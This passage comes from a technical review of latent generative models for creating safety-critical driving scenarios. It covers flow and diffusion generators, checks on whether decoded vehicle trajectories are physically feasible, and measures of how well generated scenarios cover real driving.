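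Phoolari and colleagues are mainly concerned with speed, because a simulation in which other drivers react has to replan many times, and a slow generator delays the whole simulation. They use a prediction model to propose six futures for each vehicle, and start denoising from the mean and spread of the proposals' latent vectors.

Starting from the proposals also suits the noise schedule, which never quite reaches pure noise. The noise shares rise evenly from 0.0001 to 0.05 over 100 steps, so a falls only to about 0.08 and the last noisy vector still contains 28% of the original value (√0.08). The proposals supply a guess at that remainder, which plain noise leaves out.

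In tests on 500 scenarios from the Waymo dataset, the model replanned after every tenth of a second of simulated time. About 4.8% of the vehicles collided, compared with 7.3% when a simpler method chose among the proposals and 11.7% with rule-based cars.

Five denoising steps took 91 milliseconds per plan and 25 steps took 411, so only the five-step setting is fast enough for real-time use. More steps also made the results worse, raising the collision rate to 5.6%. Without the proposals, more steps reduced collisions slightly, from 5.2% to 5.0%. The proposals apparently contribute most to the quality of the plans, and extra denoising mainly adds variation.

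Phoolari and colleagues can also guide the latent vectors toward a crash, and they measured how stronger guidance affected realism. From the mildest to the strongest setting, tested over 100 scenarios, the collision rate between the attacker and the ego vehicle rose from 18.9% to 47.8%. The attackers' off-road rate rose from 2.8% to 5.8%, and the distance from real accelerations and jerks grew from 0.53 to 0.66. A high crash rate is therefore easy to produce and means little without realism scores.

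### A flow from ordinary to critical driving

Gong and colleagues learn what danger looks like from examples, whereas guidance requires someone to specify it. They searched Waabi's driving logs for abrupt cut-ins, hard braking and similar events, and found about 500 scenarios. That was too few to train a traffic model, so they added about 10,000 simulated ones, in which a chosen car follows simple rules and either cuts in or brakes hard. They used basic checks to remove failed simulations. The whole dataset has about 20,000 scenarios of 20 seconds each, half of them real, from highways and cities.

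In the first stage, the VAE trains on both ordinary and critical driving, so it also learns from the ordinary traffic around a dangerous maneuver. Its decoder outputs steering and acceleration for each vehicle. The second stage freezes the VAE and trains a flow model only on critical scenarios. For each scenario, z₀ comes from the prior network and z₁ from the posterior network, which also receives the dangerous future. The flow model learns to map z₀ to z₁.

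At test time, the tester supplies a starting situation. The prior network produces latent vectors for an ordinary continuation, the flow moves them toward critical driving, and the decoder generates the result. The tester doesn't have to choose the attacker or the maneuver. In one example, the car ahead of the ego vehicle brakes hard, and in another, a car in the next lane cuts in.

The comparison uses about 100 real critical scenarios that Gong and colleagues held out. A near miss is a scenario in which the time to collision with the car ahead falls below 3 seconds. Collisions are measured as the average share of vehicles that collide in a scenario. Gong and colleagues label this column "SCR" in their results without spelling it out, but it matches the definition of the collision rate. Lower is better in every row except the first.

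| Measure | Plain VAE | VAE, critical data only | STRIVE | Conditional Flow-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 22.9% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 45.8% |
| Vehicles that collide | 0.7% | 0.8% | 7.0% | 1.6% |
| Median lowest time to collision | 2.93 s | 3.78 s | 1.89 s | 2.19 s |
| Distance from recorded paths | 5.71 | 7.32 | 7.22 | 6.51 |
| Difference from real speeds | 0.245 | 0.278 | 0.277 | 0.262 |
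| Difference from real accelerations | 0.101 | 0.136 | 0.151 | 0.131 |

The flow model produced twice as many near misses as the plain VAE and far fewer collisions than STRIVE. With about 100 scenarios, chance can shift these rates by about 5 percentage points, so the flow model's lead over the plain VAE is solid and its lead over STRIVE is somewhat less certain. STRIVE is designed to cause crashes, so it will produce more collisions, and may produce fewer near misses, than a method trained on recordings without collisions.

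The plain VAE stayed closer to the real critical recordings in speed, acceleration and position. The flow produces more near misses but loses some realism, though less than STRIVE does on these three measures. Gong and colleagues want to match the distribution of real critical driving, so the right near-miss rate is the one in the held-back recordings. They don't report that rate, so 45.8% could be too low or too high.

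Two of the rows also contradict each other. The plain VAE's median lowest time to collision is given as 2.93 seconds, which would put at least half its scenarios below 3 seconds, yet only 22.9% count as near misses. The same problem affects STRIVE and the flow model. At least one of the measures must differ from its description, perhaps because the near-miss count excludes some scenarios as invalid. The median would put STRIVE ahead of the flow model.

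The method is meant to turn ordinary situations into critical ones, but the measured scenarios all start from situations that really did become critical. The only evidence that it works from ordinary situations is a few examples.

The flow model also receives a label for the scenario's intended severity, which Gong and colleagues calculate from the vehicles' motion and time to collision. Without these labels, the flow model produced 31.9% near misses. Adding the labels to the VAE's prior without using flow produced 16.7%, fewer than the plain VAE. With both flow and labels, the label for the most severe category gave 50.0% near misses and the label for ordinary driving gave 28.1%.

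The mixture of training data mattered as much. With the same VAE, a flow model trained only on simulated critical scenarios reached a near-miss rate of 39.5%, and one trained only on the few hundred real ones reached 35.4%. Models trained on mixtures with 40% or 60% real data reached 58.3%. The simulated maneuvers are crude, but they seem to keep the model from memorizing the real ones.

### Stopping the flow halfway

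A flow also lets the tester adjust a scenario's severity by stopping the sampler early, for example at t = 0.5, and decoding the vector it has reached. The decoder has learned to turn latent vectors into plausible driving, so a vector halfway along the flow from lane keeping to a cut-in should decode to something like a later or gentler cut-in. Averaging the two trajectories directly would produce a car that drives along the lane marking.

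CMTS's mixing weight λ serves a similar purpose, but it interpolates linearly between one safe drive and one crash, whereas the flow follows a learned path from the tester's own starting situation.

Gong and colleagues show one scenario that becomes steadily more dangerous as t increases, and report that the average distance from the recorded critical maneuver falls smoothly. They don't report near misses or realism for partial flows. The VAE trained on both ends of the path, but points in between may fall in regions with little training data, where the decoder is least reliable. A tester would need to check the intermediate scenarios before using them as a graded series of tests.

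Gong and colleagues also note that their vehicle model ignores friction, so no car can skid, and that their labels control how severe a maneuver is but not which maneuver occurs. Their data are private, and they did not run a planner on the scenarios, so it is unclear whether these near misses reveal faults that STRIVE's crashes don't.

### Video and sensor features

All of these models produce positions and speeds, which are enough to test a planner, but a driving system that works directly from camera images needs images. Latent video models compress camera frames instead of trajectories and generate the latent vectors of future frames. Gao and colleagues place Wayve's GAIA series in this line of work. GAIA-1 generated driving video that users can control, and GAIA-2 made the views from different cameras more consistent. Cosmos-Drive-Dreams adapts a general video model to driving and takes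 a detailed map and the vehicles' boxes as input. Video alone doesn't include a list of each car's position, which is a drawback for testing. ScenarioControl generates that list first, projects it into the camera's view as a wireframe, and uses a video model to fill in the image. *FlowSim* (2026) works without rendering images. It uses flow matching to predict the internal features that the tested driving system would have computed from the next camera frame, given the previous features and the positions of the road users. The simulator therefore depends on one system's features, and a system with different features would presumably need a newly trained simulator.

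## Whether decoded scenarios obey vehicle physics

A near miss is a useful test only if a real car could have caused it. In diffusion and flow models that work on latent vectors, whether a car's motion is physically possible depends mostly on the decoder, which turns the vectors into motion. A decoder trained to reproduce positions can get them almost exactly right and still produce motion that no real car could follow.

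### Small position errors and large jerks

The reconstruction error compares the rebuilt table with the original number by number, but whether a car can follow the path depends on how quickly those numbers change from row to row. The force on the tires depends on acceleration, and abrupt steering causes jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

Suppose that one row of a decoded cut-in puts the car 1 cm too far to the left, and that the rows are 0.1 seconds apart. A standard formula estimates the lateral jerk at any row from the lateral positions in neighboring rows:

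jerk = (y₊₂ − 2y₊₁ + 2y₋₁ − y₋₂) / (2h³)

Here y₊₁ is the position one row later, y₋₂ is the position two rows earlier, and h is the time between rows. With h = 0.1 s, the denominator is 0.002, so an error of 0.01 m in y₊₁ changes the jerk by 2 × 0.01 / 0.002 = 10 m/s³, twice the limit of 5 m/s³ that Mammen and colleagues apply. The same error changes the estimated sideways speed by only 0.05 m/s and the sideways acceleration by at most 2 m/s².

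The error adds only 0.0001 m² to the sum of squares in the training loss. If the decoder shifted all 100 rows sideways by 10 cm, the sum would grow by 1 m², ten thousand times as much, but the jerk would not change. Training on position error therefore favors a jittery path in the right place over a smooth path slightly to one side.

A position error shifts the estimated jerk much more when the rows are closer together, because the formula divides by the cube of the time between them. At 25 rows per second, the rate of the roundabout recordings in rounD, a 1 cm error shifts the jerk by 156 m/s³. At 10 rows per second, the same error shifts it by 10 m/s³ with this formula, but by only 3.75 m/s³, which is within the limit, if a program applies the simplest central difference three times in a row. Mammen and colleagues state that they use central differences but not which version, so their pass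 rates aren't directly comparable with rates from another program.

### The limits and the validity rate

The last of the five layers in the evaluation protocol of Mammen and colleagues tests generated trajectories against three limits:

friction: √(a_x² + a_y²) / g ≤ 0.8

lateral acceleration: |a_y| ≤ 3 m/s²

lateral jerk: |j_y| ≤ 5 m/s³

Here a_x is the acceleration along the road, a_y is the acceleration across it, and g is 9.81 m/s². The friction limit exists because braking and turning share a tire's limited grip. On dry asphalt, the friction coefficient of 0.8 allows a total acceleration of about 7.8 m/s².

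The other two limits are much stricter than physics requires. Mammen and colleagues describe 3 m/s² as a limit for comfortable highway driving, and they cite ISO 11270, a standard for lane-keeping assistance systems, for the jerk limit. A car that moves 3.5 meters sideways along a smooth fifth-degree curve exceeds the jerk limit if it takes less than about 3.5 seconds, and the acceleration limit if it takes less than about 2.6 seconds. A scenario in which a driver swerves into the ego lane in three seconds therefore exceeds the jerk limit, although almost any car can make that maneuver and testers would want to include it.

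The physical validity rate is the share of trajectories that stay within all the limits at every moment. Real drivers don't reach 100%. Only 76.7% of the recorded cut-throughs to the right pass, so a generator that scored 100% on them would have left out the roughest quarter of real driving. Mammen and colleagues therefore report a difference:

Δ = validity rate of generated trajectories − validity rate of recorded trajectories

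A value near zero means that the generated vehicles break the limits about as often as real drivers do. A strongly negative value indicates that the generator has not learned realistic motion, and a strongly positive one indicates that its vehicles drive more cautiously than people do.

The published rates do not quite match the definition. At most 0.7% of the trajectories for recorded cut-ins to the left can break any of the three limits, but 4.1% count as invalid. The rates are consistent only if two further checks in the same table, on forward acceleration and sideways speed, also count. Mammen and colleagues give no limits for these two checks.

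Some of the recorded violations are probably measurement errors. Among recorded cut-ins to the right, 6.9% break the friction limit but only 0.7% break the lateral acceleration limit. At least 6.2% must therefore show acceleration or braking above 7.2 m/s² at some point, which is close to the deceleration in an emergency stop. That seems unlikely in so many ordinary cut-ins. A false jump of 1.5 m/s in the recorded speed within 0.2 seconds would produce an apparent acceleration this large.

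### Results for the VAE and the GAN

The VAE in these tests is the guided version trained on the German highway maneuvers, which are labeled by the direction the other car moves.

| Maneuver | Valid, recorded | Valid, VAE | Valid, GAN | Within jerk limit, recorded | Within jerk limit, VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in left | 95.9% | 90.8% | 13.3% | 99.5% | 92.0% |
| Cut-in right | 85.3% | 89.6% | 12.4% | 96.5% | 97.6% |
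| Cut-out left | 99.5% | 99.5% | 10.1% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Cut-out right | 88.3% | about 92% | 5.2% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| Cut-through left | 84.3% | 74.5% | 7.8% | 98.3% | 76.6% |
| Cut-through right | 76.7% | 78.5% | 7.9% | 95.7% | 91.4% |

For five of the six scenario types, the VAE's validity rate is within about 5 percentage points of the recordings' rate. For cut-throughs to the left, it is 9.8 points lower, mainly because the share within the jerk limit falls by 21.7 points. Mammen and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data contain few cut-throughs and because calculating jerk magnifies small errors. They did not test the first explanation, for example by training on equal numbers of each type. The VAE also reconstructs cut-throughs to the right relatively badly, yet the share of these within the jerk limit falls by only 4.3 points.

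The overall validity rate understates how much more often the VAE's trajectories break the jerk limit than recorded ones do. In the recordings, 12.2% of cut-throughs to the left break the limit on sideways speed, but only 1.7% break the jerk limit, so most of the fast ones are smooth. The VAE produces fast cut-throughs about as often (12.0%), but at least four fifths of them also break the jerk limit. These trajectories already fail the speed check, so the validity rate falls by much less than the share within the jerk limit. Testers therefore need the result of each check as well as the total.

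For cut-ins and cut-outs to the right, the VAE's scenarios pass the physics check more often than the recorded ones, mostly because their forward acceleration is gentler. The VAE may have removed false jumps in speed, real hard braking, or both.

The GAN passes between 5% and 13% of the time, although the accompanying text gives single-digit rates for all six types. Of its cut-in trajectories, 84 to 93% have a plausible lateral speed, but only 14 to 26% stay within the jerk limit. Small random errors in position would produce this pattern.

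Mammen and colleagues also tested a small transformer and a small recurrent network, which continue a maneuver from its first recorded rows. The transformer fails for a different reason from the GAN. For cut-ins to the left, 72% of its trajectories stay within the jerk limit, but only 19% stay within the forward-acceleration limit. The recurrent network's validity rate is lowest for cut-throughs to the right, at 0.6%, and highest for cut-throughs to the left, at 55.8%. Both models' results vary noticeably with the number of rows they receive.

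The transformer and the recurrent network were deliberately as minimal as the GAN, so their low rates, like the GAN's, don't show how well these architectures can perform. There is other evidence against GANs, because even the tuned ones in the 2025 comparison produced output too noisy to use directly in a simulator.

### Comparison with the Waymo challenge score

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark for simulated traffic, measures how well simulated behavior matches the statistical distribution of recorded behavior. Mammen and colleagues used the motion part of the benchmark's score to evaluate four generators on the ExiD recordings. The table shows these scores beside the validity rates of the same trajectories.

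| Measure | VAE | GAN | Transformer | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge score (lower is better) | 2.9 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| Difference in validity rate (points) | +10.9 | −85.6 | −85.9 | −64.9 |

The rankings by challenge score and validity rate clearly agree only on the VAE, although Mammen and colleagues call them consistent. The recurrent network has the worst challenge score but the second-best validity rate. The GAN and the transformer rank in the same order on both measures, but their validity rates differ by only 0.3 points.

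They also describe the validity rates of the other three models as near zero, but the table implies that the recurrent network's rate is between 21% and 24%. This range follows from limits on the recorded rate, which must be at least 85.9% because the transformer's rate can't be below 0%, and at most 89.1% because the VAE's can't be above 100%.

The two measures can disagree because the challenge score pools values from many moments, while one bad moment makes a whole trajectory invalid. Suppose 2% of the jerk values in a set exceed the limit. If they are scattered at random over trajectories of 100 rows, only about 13% of the trajectories have none (0.98¹⁰⁰). If they all belong to a few violent maneuvers, 98% of the trajectories can pass, even though the pooled distribution of jerk is the same.

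### Decoding curves instead of rows

One remedy is to have the decoder output the parameters of a smooth curve and calculate the rows from it. Krajewski and colleagues did this in 2019 with BézierVAE. A Bézier curve is a polynomial defined by a few control points. With six of them, the lateral position is

y(s) = (1−s)⁵P₀ + 5s(1−s)⁴P₁ + 10s²(1−s)³P₂ + 10s³(1−s)²P₃ + 5s⁴(1−s)P₄ + s⁵P₅

where s runs from 0 to 1 over the maneuver. If P₀ to P₂ are 3.5 meters and P₃ to P₅ are 0, the car moves smoothly from the next lane to the center of the ego lane, with no sideways speed or acceleration at either end. If the maneuver takes five seconds, an error of 1 cm in a control point changes the jerk by at most 0.014 m/s³, compared with 10 m/s³ for an error in a single row.

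Chen and colleagues report that Krajewski and colleagues also added new loss terms to BézierVAE, so the Bézier curves may not account for all of its improvement over its predecessor.

An equation in the decoder can also make limits on a vehicle's motion easy to check. In the descriptive VAE of Neumeier and colleagues, the sideways movement is an S-curve with size s and steepness k, and its highest jerk is sk³/8. For a lane change of 3.5 meters, the jerk stays within 5 m/s³ if k is below about 2.25. A tester can therefore enforce the jerk limit directly in the latent space.

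A smooth path isn't always one that a car can drive. In *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions*, Cui, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) used 240 hours of recorded driving to compare several kinds of output for a network that predicts a vehicle's motion over the next six seconds. They counted a trajectory as infeasible if its turning radius at any point was too small for the vehicle, which is below about 3 meters for a midsize sedan.

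| Network output | Position error after 6 s | Heading error after 6 s | Infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 4.25 m | 7.7° | 26.0% |
| Positions and headings | 4.32 m | 7.1° | 20.7% |
| Second-degree polynomial | 4.39 m | 31.4° | 20.8% |
| Third-degree polynomial | 4.66 m | 16.1° | 15.5% |
| Acceleration and steering | 4.21 m | 4.9° | 0% |

The polynomials were smooth, but 15 to 21% of them were infeasible. In one example, the second-degree curve cut the corner of a right turn. In another, it made a car stopping at a red light start to reverse. A more flexible curve would avoid these mistakes but could also wiggle more.

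The turning-radius test works best at low speeds, where the network that output positions produced most of its infeasible trajectories. A sideways error of 1 cm at 1 m/s gives a turning radius of about half a meter, which fails the test. At 30 m/s, the same error gives a radius of about 450 meters, which passes even though the jerk is far over its limit. Testers of highway cut-ins therefore need the jerk check, and testers of city traffic need both.

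### Decoding acceleration and steering

The last row of the table shows the most thorough change to the decoder. The network of Cui and colleagues outputs an acceleration a and a steering angle γ for each time step, and a kinematic bicycle model calculates the resulting motion. The model treats the car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel:

β = arctan(l_r tan γ / (l_f + l_r))

change in x per second = v cos(ψ + β)

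change in y per second = v sin(ψ + β)

change in heading ψ per second = (v / l_r) sin β

change in speed v per second = a

Here l_f and l_r are the distances from the car's center to its front and rear wheels, and β is the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel. In this model, a stationary car can't turn and no car can slide sideways.

These equations are differentiable, so the network can train on position errors as usual, without needing recorded actions. *Real-World Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation Made Stable* (2024), the *ReGentS* paper, notes that most datasets don't contain recorded actions, so researchers who need them have to estimate them from the trajectories.

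The bicycle model eliminated infeasible trajectories without making the positions less accurate, and it reduced the heading error by more than a third. The distributions of acceleration and turning rate also came closer to the recorded ones. A similar design with a constant turning rate and acceleration within each step also had no infeasible trajectories, but its position error was higher, at 4.61 meters.

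Cui and colleagues limit acceleration to 8 m/s² and steering to 45°, but these limits still allow physically impossible turns at high speed. At 30 m/s, a car with a 2.8 m wheelbase would reach the friction limit at a steering angle of only about 1.4°. At 45°, the equations give a sideways acceleration of about 29 g, and only the training data make such an output unlikely. A steering limit that shrinks as speed rises would solve the problem. Jerk needs a separate limit, because acceleration can go from +8 to −8 m/s² in a single step.

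Researchers largely agree on where the bicycle model applies. *Imagining The Road Ahead* (2021) reports that the model described the recorded trajectories in the INTERACTION dataset almost perfectly after fitting one length for each vehicle, and that it is accurate as long as the vehicle isn't skidding or sliding. *Self-Supervised Action-Space Prediction for Automated Driving* (2021) calls the exceptions rare and easy to detect. This is reasonable for predicting ordinary traffic, but the exceptions should be more common in the results of a search for dangerous scenarios, which favors hard braking and sharp swerves, where tires are most likely to slip.

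It is less clear how much the bicycle model reduces accuracy. Rempe and colleagues also trained STRIVE's traffic model without it, and that version predicted positions more accurately. The two versions were trained on different sets of vehicle types, so the bicycle model may not account for the whole difference. Rempe and colleagues kept the bicycle model because the search leaves the region of latent space the decoder learned. *RiskFlow*, a flow model from 2026, also generates actions (acceleration and turning rate) and calculates positions from them.

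### Adding physics to the loss

A decoder can also be left free to output any trajectory, with a training penalty for violating the equations of vehicle motion. Fischer, Rösch and colleagues (2024), in *PITA*, tested this on single vehicles from the rounD roundabout recordings. Each trajectory has 350 positions, 0.04 seconds apart, and the autoencoder compresses their 700 coordinates to 320 numbers.

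The PITA decoder outputs six numbers for each moment: the position (x and y), heading θ, speed v, acceleration a, and path curvature κ. Fischer and colleagues use curvature instead of steering angle because the recordings don't include each vehicle's wheelbase. The physics loss adds up how far the output departs from the bicycle model:

physics loss = w₁(x′ − v cos θ)² + w₂(y′ − v sin θ)² + w₃(θ′ − vκ)² + w₄(v′ − a)² + w₅κ² + w₆a²

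A prime marks a rate of change, calculated from neighboring rows. The second term grows if the decoded positions imply a sideways jump that doesn't match the decoded heading and speed. The last two terms penalize excessive curvature and acceleration.

A car that stays at zero, with no speed and no acceleration, also satisfies all the equations perfectly, and early versions of the model collapsed to this useless output when the physics loss had too much weight. Fischer and colleagues therefore start the weight below 1% of its final value and raise it exponentially during training.

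The PITA paper compares two versions of its autoencoder, one weighted toward reconstruction and one toward physics, with a plain autoencoder and an autoencoder that decodes actions through a vehicle model. The plain autoencoder had the lowest position error, but following its paths would have required unrealistically high acceleration and curvature. The action-based autoencoder's paths were feasible by design, but it had the highest position error. Both PITA versions fell between these two on every measure, and the one weighted toward reconstruction came close to the plain autoencoder's position error.

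Differences between the tasks may explain why the action-based model has a high error while Cui and colleagues found no loss of accuracy. Their network predicts only six seconds ahead and starts from a measured position and speed. The action-based autoencoder has to estimate the starting state and then add up 350 steps, so its errors have longer to accumulate. A forecast is also about 4 meters off after six seconds because nobody knows what the driver will do, so a 20 cm loss of precision would hardly show in a forecast but would be obvious in a reconstruction.

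The recordings were less smooth than the action-based model's output but smoother than the output of both PITA versions. A decoder's output can therefore be smoother than real driving, as the VAE's high validity rate on ExiD also suggests.

A physics loss is easy to add to an existing network, but it doesn't guarantee that decoded trajectories obey the physics equations. It trains the decoder to follow them for latent vectors like those in training, and a generator may draw vectors from the gaps between those. Fischer and colleagues tested only reconstructions of recorded trajectories, so it is unknown how well PITA's decoder follows the equations for new latent vectors. An action-based decoder follows them for any latent vector, which is a good reason to prefer it for searches like STRIVE's.

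### Filtering and correcting after generation

The simplest remedy is to discard every trajectory that breaks a limit, without changing the generator. This takes little computation, because each attempt takes only milliseconds and a tester needs about 19 attempts per valid trajectory even at the GAN's lowest validity rate of 5.2%.

Filtering out trajectories that break physical limits leaves a set that no longer represents what the generator learned. Suppose that 10% of generated cut-ins are sharp and 90% are gentle, and that 40% of the sharp ones and 90% of the gentle ones pass the filter. Only 4.7% of the remaining cut-ins are then sharp. If a planner crashes only in sharp cut-ins, filtering cuts its measured crash rate by about half. A tester can correct for this by filtering each group separately and generating more scenarios until each group regains its original share, but this works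 only for groups the tester has defined. The filter also has to use limits that real drivers stay within. The limits in the protocol would remove 23% of the recorded cut-throughs to the right.

A tester can also repair trajectories instead of discarding them. *PhysVarMix* (2025), a method for predicting trajectories, passes its output through a smoother based on model predictive control, which plans a series of control inputs under the constraints of a vehicle model. The paper reports that this makes the paths kinematically feasible without reducing accuracy or diversity. *Learning Sampling Distribution and Safety Filter for Autonomous Driving with VQ-VAE* (2024) applies a related idea to a planner's own trajectories. A learned safety filter processes 100-point candidate paths proposed by an autoencoder variant.

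Neither method was built to generate test scenarios, where repairing a trajectory carries an extra risk. Smoothing a violent cut-in recovers the intended maneuver if the violence comes from decoder noise, but it makes the test gentler if the model learned the swerve from careless drivers. The trajectory alone isn't enough to tell which case applies. Moving the car by 30 cm can also turn a collision into a near miss, so testers should calculate measures such as time to collision after the repair.

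### What these checks leave out

All of the remedies and the validity rate treat each vehicle separately, so they do not rule out collisions. If a generated car starts to cross into the ego lane 3 meters ahead of the ego vehicle and drives 2 m/s more slowly, it will overlap the ego vehicle by a meter two seconds later unless one of them changes speed. Its path can still be smooth and stay within every limit. Two generated cars can also move into the same gap from opposite sides, each on a valid trajectory.

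Human behavior matters as well as collisions. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² on an empty road stays within the friction limit, but hardly any driver would do this without a reason. The reason is normally in the surrounding traffic, so one trajectory isn't enough to judge the maneuver. The full Waymo challenge score includes measures of collisions, driving off the road and time to collision, but Mammen and colleagues left these out of their comparison. STRIVE comes closer to judging vehicles in the context of traffic, because it penalizes collisions between the other vehicles and searches for a way the ego vehicle could have escaped.

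The limits are also set for a single kind of car and road. A friction value of 0.8 applies to dry asphalt, and a lane change that is possible there may be impossible on ice. The friction limit is the same for speeding up and braking, although a 1,500 kg car traveling at 40 m/s would need about 420 kW to accelerate at 7 m/s². The German tables don't record whether the other vehicle is a truck. Because the recordings were corrected for bends, the calculated sideways acceleration leaves out the part from following the road. On a curve with a radius of 1,000 meters, this part is about 1 m/s² at 32 m/s, a third of the lateral limit.

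These tables also omit the distance between the vehicles, which is a bigger problem. A driver cutting in chooses speed and timing based on how much room there is. The VAE learned speeds and sideways movements without that distance, so a tester who adds one afterward may combine a relaxed lane change with a gap that no relaxed driver would have accepted.

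## How much of real driving the samples cover

A real car might be able to drive every cut-in in a generated set, and the set could still leave out much of what happens on the road. "Coverage" can mean three things here:

- The samples cover the training data if every kind of recorded cut-in also appears among the generated ones.
- The training data cover real driving if every kind of cut-in that happens on the road appears in the recordings.
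- The samples match real frequencies if a kind that makes up 1% of real cut-ins also makes up 1% of the generated ones.

A generator can reproduce its training data perfectly even if those data leave out important parts of real driving. Suppose a car cutting in and then braking to a standstill happens once in 10,000 hours. The 1,735 hours of German recordings then have an 84% chance of containing no example, and a generator trained on them could produce one only by combining other maneuvers by chance. Held-back recordings don't reveal the gap, because they come from the same 1,735 hours. If an event never occurs in that time, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that it happens less often than about once in 580 hours, or once in 58,000 km at 100 km/h.

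### Comparing samples with the training data

The matching and coverage scores in the Volvo Cars study compare generated and recorded cut-ins by finding the nearest recorded one for each generated one. The coverage score counts every recording equally, so a generator that leaves out a type of cut-in making up 0.1% of the recordings loses at most 0.1 percentage points. The score also has no distance limit, so a bad sample can make a rare recording count as covered. For example, the recording nearest to an impossibly violent generated cut-in is probably the sharpest one.

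Clustering checks whether generated cut-ins fall into the same groups as real ones. Hoseini, Rahrovani and Haghir Chehreghani (2020), in *A Generic Framework for Clustering Vehicle Motion Trajectories*, applied it to the two latent GAN designs from the Volvo study. Their method calculates time-warping distances between trajectories, places them on a two-dimensional map, and groups points connected by chains of close neighbors. The task was to separate cut-ins from cars passing on the left and on the right.

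With 128 real cut-ins and 256 trajectories of each other type, the clusters matched the true labels poorly (a Rand index of 0.55, where 1 is perfect). Adding 128 generated cut-ins from either GAN raised the index to 1. Hoseini and colleagues take this as further evidence that the generated trajectories are of high quality. It shows that they look like cut-ins, but 128 near-copies of one cut-in would probably give the same result. The same two GAN designs covered only about half of the recorded cut-ins in the Volvo study. Clustering is also weak for unusual cut-ins, because there are usually too few of them to form their own cluster.

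A third approach compares the whole distribution of generated scenarios with that of recorded ones. *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Hof and colleagues, 2022) compares complete scenarios rather than one quantity at a time, because a generator can match the recorded speeds and the recorded gaps separately and still combine high speeds with small gaps far too often.

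Their data come from 63 hours of driving by 20 people in one test car, and contain 289 cut-ins and 1,150 cases of the car ahead slowing down. Each cut-in consists of 103 numbers: the other car's speed and lateral position at 50 moments, the duration, the ego vehicle's starting speed, and the starting distance between the cars. The score is

score = W(test, generated) + β [W(test, generated) − W(training, generated)]

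where W is the Wasserstein distance, as in the Wasserstein GAN. The term in brackets is large if the generated scenarios are much closer to the training recordings than to the held-back test recordings, which is a sign of copying. De Gelder and colleagues set its weight β to 0.25.

Their generator compresses each recording to a few numbers with a linear method closely related to principal component analysis. It creates a new scenario by picking a recording at random and adding a little noise to its compressed numbers. On braking scenarios, using four compressed numbers, it scored 0.843, where lower is better, compared with 0.967 for redrawing recordings from the training set.

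Nearly all of this difference comes from the copying penalty. Redrawn recordings are almost identical to the training set, so their score is about 1.25 times their distance from the test set, which implies a distance of roughly 0.77. The generated scenarios are about equally far from the test set but roughly 0.5 from the training set. Measured only by Wasserstein distance from the test set, the generator would therefore look no better than redrawn recordings.

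The score is also insensitive to rare events. Suppose 0.1% of real cut-ins are emergencies, 10 units away from all the others on a scale where a typical quantity has a standard deviation of 1. Leaving them out of the generated samples adds only about 0.01 to the distance. A test set of 58 held-back cut-ins also has a 94% chance of containing no emergencies. All three kinds of measure can detect a missing common maneuver, but a tester who cares about rare ones has to define them beforehand and count them separately.

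### Why distances in the latent space mislead

Coverage measured on latent vectors can misrepresent how varied the trajectories are, because the decoder stretches some directions more than others. In the guided VAE of Mammen and colleagues, a small step in dimension 5 clearly changed the speed, while the same step in six other dimensions had no practically significant effect. Two points one unit apart can therefore decode to very different cut-ins or to nearly identical ones. Latent vectors are still convenient for measuring coverage because they are short and all have the same length.

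Training can also compress the tail. The KL term pulls encoded recordings toward a bell curve, while quantities such as braking strength often have a long tail. Suppose the hardest braking in each scenario follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 m/s², and one latent number encodes it in order of strength:

| Latent value | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest braking (m/s²) | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 1.84 | 3.78 | 6.61 |

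In this latent space, the step from −2 to −1 changes the braking by 0.15 m/s², while the step from 2 to 3 changes it by 2.8 m/s². A tester who spaces scenarios evenly therefore tests many levels of very gentle braking and skips most of the range where a planner is likely to fail.

Having many dimensions makes this worse because, as Hoseini and colleagues point out, pairwise distances become almost equal. Two random draws from a standard normal distribution in 10 dimensions are typically 4.4 units apart, give or take 1. In 320 dimensions, the size of a ten-vehicle scene in STRIVE, they are about 25 units apart, still give or take 1, so the nearest neighbor is hardly nearer than any other point. It is safer to decode the vectors and compare physical quantities. The tester still has to decide how many meters of gap count as much as 1 m/s of speed, but that choice is at least explicit.

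### Checking recordings against a list

Generated scenarios can't show what their training data lack, so finding those gaps needs a separate check. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024), de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp propose several coverage measures and test them on highD, a dataset of drone recordings of German highways. They treat each of about 110,000 vehicles as the ego vehicle once. In more than 40,000 km of driving, they find over 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories, such as following a car at steady speed (102,308 scenarios), cut-ins (2,992) and merging into an occupied lane (819).

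Their tag-based measure starts from a list of tags that describe the conditions the system should handle:

coverage(n) = sum of min(n, N) over all pairs of tag and category / (n × number of pairs)

Here N is the number of recorded scenarios in a category that carry a tag, and n is the number the tester requires. With 18 tags and 10 categories, there are 180 pairs. The rarest pair has 12 scenarios, in which the ego vehicle changes lanes with another car behind it while some vehicle changes lanes to the right. At n = 10, every pair counts in full, so coverage is 100%. At n = 100, the rarest pair contributes only 12 of a possible 100, so coverage falls below 100%.

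At least one of the 10 categories applied during about 75% of the recorded time. In the rest, the ego vehicle had no other vehicle around it or none that fitted a category. Adding a category for "no leading vehicle" would raise the share to 100%.

A third measure is the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in some scenario. It reached 100% only for vehicles in the ego lane no more than 10 meters ahead. At 15 meters, the scenarios already left out cars in traffic jams that were ahead of the leading car. The share fell sharply when the researchers included neighboring lanes or traffic behind.

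All these percentages depend on the lists of tags and categories. The 18 tags describe vehicle types, positions and movements, but not weather, light or road layout, so a score of 100% does not show whether the samples cover driving in snow. De Gelder and colleagues warn that very general categories, such as "driving on motorway", make it easy to cover all the recorded time, and that false detections can also raise the percentage.

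Coverage is different from completeness, which concerns missing details within the data. The German tables could include every cut-in on the road and still be incomplete, because they omit the gap between the cars.

### How many recordings are enough

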